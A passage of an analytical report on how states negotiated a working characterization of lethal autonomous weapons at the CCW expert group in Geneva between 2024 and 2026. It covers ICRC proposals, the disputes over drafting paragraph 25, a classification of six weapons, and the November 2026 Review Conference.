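The two-tier approach does not solve verification either. The ICRC acknowledged in 2021 that many remote-controlled weapons already identify, track or select targets by themselves. Letting them fire as well would take only "a software upgrade or even just a change of doctrine". Remote-controlled sentry guns at some borders and bases already pick out people but fire only when a person authorizes the shot. An inspector could examine such a gun closely and still not know whether it would need that authorization a week later.

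Earlier treaties mostly define weapons by what their makers designed them to do. The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. It excludes munitions whose incendiary effects are incidental, such as smoke and illumination rounds. A white phosphorus shell made to produce smoke can therefore fall outside the protocol, although it can cause terrible burns. The 1995 protocol covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not other military lasers that blind as a side effect.

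The 1997 landmine treaty tightened this kind of wording. The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 had defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode through a person's presence, proximity or contact. The landmine treaty dropped "primarily", so a state could not keep such a mine by claiming it had some other main purpose. Anti-vehicle mines remained lawful, even with a device that sets them off when someone tampers with them.

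An inspector can usually test a claim about a mine's design, because a fuse that a footstep sets off differs physically from one that needs the weight of a vehicle. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also relies partly on features that someone can count or inspect. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. States thus exempted some weapons partly because they find their own targets, and the ICRC now classes sensor-fused munitions of this general kind as autonomous.

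Two attack drones can be physically identical even if only one has software that lets it fire without approval. A treaty that covered only drones "primarily designed" to choose their own targets would be easy to evade, because a maker could describe that function as a backup for when the radio fails.

A treaty can still work without inspections. The blinding lasers protocol has no inspection system, and neither does the duty to avoid disproportionate harm. But states probably have more to fear from cheating over autonomous weapons than over blinding lasers. According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons attract armies because they offer faster attacks, drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, and more weapons per operator. A country that gave up these advantages could lose a battle to one that had only pretended to. Some limits would be easier to check than others. Investigators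 can often establish what a weapon hit and whether civilians were nearby, but they may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether a person chose the target.

### What the ICRC would prohibit in 2026

One of the two prohibitions the ICRC still proposes covers unpredictable weapons, whose workings and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain with reasonable certainty. The ICRC thinks weapons using machine learning, and some swarms, are likely to qualify. It is most concerned about weapons whose behaviour can change after launch.

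The other prohibition covers weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes text that applies to weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", language taken from the mine treaties. The text covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, so it would also apply if an army took a weapon built to hit vehicles and set it to target soldiers. The ICRC's main reason is that a target profile cannot reliably capture whether a person is a civilian, is wounded or is trying to surrender, and that a person's status can change between launch and strike. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

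All other autonomous weapons would face restrictions. Users could aim them only at objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians are present. The rules would limit how long each weapon operates, over what area and how many times it can strike. As far as feasible, people would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that wasn't feasible, the weapon would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

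Neither prohibition would clearly ban any of the six test weapons. Ships could keep using the Phalanx against missiles at sea much as they do now. The Harpy could still attack military radars, but it could not spend hours searching for them over a town. An army that laid anti-vehicle mines would have to keep civilian traffic away, because a bus can trigger the mines just as a tank can.

The hardest case would be a drone that recognizes tanks with software trained on images. It targets objects, but its user may be unable to explain why it identified a particular shape as a tank. Whether the ban on unpredictable weapons applied would depend on how much certainty the rules required, and the ICRC does not give a figure.

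The GGE's summer 2026 draft left out both the ban on targeting people and the limit to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC argued that this significantly weakened the text but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, posted on its law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, urges states to reconsider a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

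## How Geneva agreed a working characterization, 2024 to 2026

The wording states adopted in September 2026 began as a draft by the GGE's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. In 2024 he gathered the states' proposals into one document, called the rolling text, and revised it between rounds of talks for almost two years. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions from 26 November 2024 onwards.

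### The drafts

Much of the early argument was about which verbs to include in the characterization. The group dropped "identify" in May 2025, leaving "select" and "engage", and restored it that December. It also debated whether a weapon had to perform all the listed tasks by itself or only one of them, as in Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. Norway had wanted identification alone to be enough, and called it a big concession to accept that all the tasks were required.

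The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The combination had to be able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Three subparagraphs qualified this:

- A: a weapon still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.
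- B: it still counts if its users only damage objects or injure people.
- C: states may change the description later and exclude certain types of system.

In June 2026 the chair added a second sentence to subparagraph A, which excluded a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Norway called the June version a marked step back, because the new sentence narrowed the scope. The passage became paragraph 25 of the draft final report in July. In August the ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken it or reduce its scope.

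The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September, in a session that the chair prolonged by "stopping the clock". AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that weekend that the text was not yet public. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which is the only authoritative source for the wording of paragraph 25. The phrases quoted below come from drafts and the debate, so the adopted wording may differ in detail. However, the chair put the group's understanding of the paragraph on record a few hours before adoption. The UN made its transcripts of these sessions with speech-recognition software and does not treat them as official records.

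### Lethal force

Russia argued that the main sentence should require a person's death, because the group's mandate concerned lethal weapons. Otherwise, it said, the description would include attacks that damaged only infrastructure. The United States, India and Israel asked for a milder phrase, "with lethal force" (United Nations, 2026, transcript of 31 August). India was willing to delete subparagraph B if that phrase was added.

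France replied that IHL contains no definition of lethality, and Switzerland expected the addition to create new disputes about interpretation. Norway objected that if death is part of the definition, nobody can tell whether a weapon is a LAWS until someone has fired it. This is a strong argument against the Russian wording but not against the American one, since engineers can judge in advance whether a warhead is able to kill.

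The chair's redraft that afternoon included "with lethal force". According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September, Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. Belgium, Norway, Canada and Denmark preferred a Swiss compromise, "with force". Germany could accept "with lethal force" if subparagraph B stayed unchanged.

On the last evening, the chair recorded that the main sentence and subparagraph B belong together, and that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. The text therefore probably still includes some phrase about force, but a weapon needs only the ability to use such force. A Harpy's warhead can kill the people operating a radar, so the Harpy counts whether the phrase is "force" or "lethal force". The choice matters mainly for the weapons that Belgium mentioned.

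### Capability, purpose and separate parts

China wanted the text to specify that LAWS are designed to kill people. Israel proposed replacing "can" with "is designed to", which it considered normal in weapons treaties. India also preferred "designed to" but did not insist on it, and distinguished it from "primarily designed", the phrase used in the incendiary weapons protocol. Norway answered that armies can use most weapons for several purposes and that a designer's intention is hard to prove. It added that requiring intent to kill would limit the category to anti-personnel weapons. The chair was also wary, and suggested that he did not much admire the protocol that used such wording.

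Contrary to the Chinese and Israeli position, the chair recorded the understanding that the characterization depends only on what a system can do, not on its design purpose or primary function. A system therefore cannot be excluded because it was "primarily designed" for another purpose.

A capability test can also cover too few weapons if it requires too much. South Africa suggested that a LAWS must be able to "positively identify" its target. Norway sympathized with the aim but pointed out that the change would exclude weapons too crude to identify anything reliably, which are more worrying than accurate ones.

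The dispute over "functionally integrated" was about weapons whose parts are in different places. Russia wanted the description to cover a system whose sensors, command equipment and launcher are separate units. The United States agreed that the functions should be integrated but disliked the phrase. Israel feared the phrase would cover outside data sources that only feed a weapon, and India worried about civilian uses of the components. The chair's redraft referred instead to components that "operate together", which Israel called a positive step and Norway, Germany and South Africa supported. Under that wording, a drone that finds tanks and a distant launcher that fires at them automatically would form one autonomous weapon.

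### A munition that hunts tanks for six hours

Suppose a commander sends a munition over a wide area for six hours to attack tanks, and nobody knows which tanks it will find. Under the first sentence of subparagraph A, the munition is still a LAWS even though people wrote its target profile, because determining "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof" does not exclude a system. The second sentence would exclude it if the commander had determined a "specific group of targets", and the commander might claim that the enemy tanks in that area are such a group.

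Pakistan warned that this claim could make the paragraph meaningless. Soldiers usually define groups by their characteristics, so if any group defined that way is specific, the second sentence cancels the first. Pakistan's main example, a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time, was very close to this one. Pakistan preferred the chair's March wording, which mentioned specific targets but not groups. Failing that, it asked the chair to record that shared characteristics alone do not make a group specific.

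The ICRC proposed a smaller change, from the chair's "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets", so that each target in the group, such as each tank, would have to be specific. Switzerland, Austria and Brazil agreed. The chair had already explained that he avoided this order because mentioning the group adds nothing if people choose every target individually.

Other states wanted to keep the exclusion. Türkiye would discuss changes of wording only if the exclusion was kept in full. China proposed deleting the first sentence because it feared the sentence could classify ordinary missiles as LAWS. Without that sentence, though, the commander could argue that choosing tanks as the target type was itself human intervention.

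The chair kept both sentences and recorded how to read them, according to the United Nations transcript of the last evening. A specific group is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose a category and the system selects which objects in it to attack, the first sentence applies and the system remains a LAWS, so the six-hour munition counts as one.

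The understanding that the chair read out gives Pakistan the substance of what it wanted and comes close to the Pentagon's definition of a "specific target group". But it is weaker than wording in the paragraph itself, because a government that preferred the commander's interpretation could argue that it had agreed only to the text.

The result changes if the commander has seen a column of ten tanks and sends the munition after that column. Norway cited a convoy moving down a particular road as a similar example of a group that the second sentence excludes. But the column may disperse before the munition arrives. If the munition can recognize tanks but cannot tell these ten from others, it may attack any tank it encounters. The chair's understanding does not specify how reliably a weapon must find the chosen group.

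Brazil accepted that the second sentence should exclude fire-and-forget missiles, which fly briefly. But it worried that a loitering munition could search for one chosen target for hours or days while conditions around that target changed. Brazil would have excluded a system only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Under that test, the munition sent after the column would probably count as a LAWS again.

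The chair proposed "the moment of engagement" instead. Britain preferred to refer to the circumstances of the attack, and the United States preferred to refer to its timing. Singapore objected that nobody determines the weather or what the enemy does, so operators can only take the anticipated circumstances into account. Israel opposed any such condition, arguing that a person who has chosen the target has already made the critical judgment. China added that some weapons since the First World War have gone off only when something triggered them. Their users cannot know that moment in advance, it said, so the condition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the category.

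The chair mentioned neither time nor circumstances in the final understandings on paragraph 25, which suggests that states dropped the condition. If they did, the munition sent after the column is outside the characterization even if it searches for six hours.

### The duty to verify each target

Sari offers a legal reason for drawing the line at the specific target. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari divides this duty into four tasks. The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, determine the target's legal status, and confirm that the object about to be struck is that target.

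Before launching the tank-hunting munition, people can establish that tanks are military objectives, write the target profile and decide how close a match must be. They cannot confirm that an object its sensor detects in the fifth hour is a tank. The munition must do that unless it refers the decision to a person. Sari argues that if the commander has picked out a particular tank, people can complete all four tasks before launch. The exclusion in subparagraph A would then begin exactly at the point where the machine no longer performs any part of a legal duty.

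This works well for a short flight but is less convincing in Brazil's case. A munition that searches for one chosen tank for six hours must also confirm that it has found the right one, and what its operators verified before launch may no longer be true.

Sari adds that the ICRC's demand that every legal assessment be made before activation would, taken strictly, make all autonomous weapons unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. Sari considers three ways for a weapon to comply after launch. It could return the decision to a person, which slows the attack. It could assess proportionality itself, which is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or it could break off any attack that might harm civilians or civilian property, which is technically easiest but means giving up some lawful attacks.

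Sari advised dropping "identify" and treating it as part of selecting, but the chair's final understanding still refers to identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

### The six weapons under paragraph 25

These results follow the chair's recorded reading.

| Weapon | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Probably outside | A simple trigger reacts to a vehicle but does not identify or select it |
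| Phalanx in automatic mode | LAWS | The system chooses among incoming objects, and its cannon can kill |
| HARM fired at a known radar | Outside | The crew determine the specific target |
| Harpy searching an area | LAWS | Its signal library describes a category, and the munition finds the individual radar |
| Drone with self-guidance at the end | Outside | The operator marks the target |
| Target-listing software | Outside on its own | The software engages nothing, and a person approves each target |

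Mines are the least certain case. A mine with sensors that distinguish a tank from a lorry arguably identifies its target. China argued that the talks should not cover long-established weapons that other rules already regulate, and subparagraph C would let states exclude mines by name later.

Some governments may also dislike the Phalanx result. Norway said that certain delegations wanted to keep close-in defensive guns out of the characterization as far as possible. Norway itself saw no harm in including them, since they raise few concerns about human control. The exclusion does not clearly keep these guns out, because the crew do not determine which incoming missile the gun will shoot.

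Whether some systems count as LAWS under the characterization depends on how they are used in a particular attack. A Phalanx whose crew pick each target does not count, although the same gun can also select targets automatically. A HARM fired at a radar whose presence is only suspected would arguably be a LAWS, as it would under the ICRC's definition. Target-listing software could become part of a LAWS if an army connected it to a launcher that fired without human approval.

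This classification matches the American one, except in its reason for leaving out the mine. Britain and China accepted it by joining the consensus, although their own earlier definitions had covered none of the six weapons. They gave up little because, as Pakistan emphasized, paragraph 25 neither prohibits nor permits anything, and states can modify it later. Norway expected that narrowing a broad description would be easier than widening a narrow one.

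### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Reaching agreement had required cuts elsewhere. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful systems before presenting the draft on 3 September. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

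States then disagreed about what work should follow. At a preparatory meeting in September, according to a United Nations transcript, Russia asked for a new mandate for the expert group to serve as a forum for discussion, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria replied that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Britain wanted a mandate that built on the report and could win broad support. China asked for one acceptable to everybody.

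The number of states ready to negotiate on the chair's text had grown from the 42 that joined a Brazilian statement in September 2025 to over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the issue, told AFP that Brazil, Ireland and Norway were leading the effort to begin negotiations, and that the main opponents included the United States, Russia, India and Israel.

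The conference met from 16 to 20 November and ended without a negotiating mandate, a result Ziegler calls a minimal consensus. The parties agreed to two more years of work and left the legal form of any outcome undecided. This was much closer to Russia's request than to Austria's.
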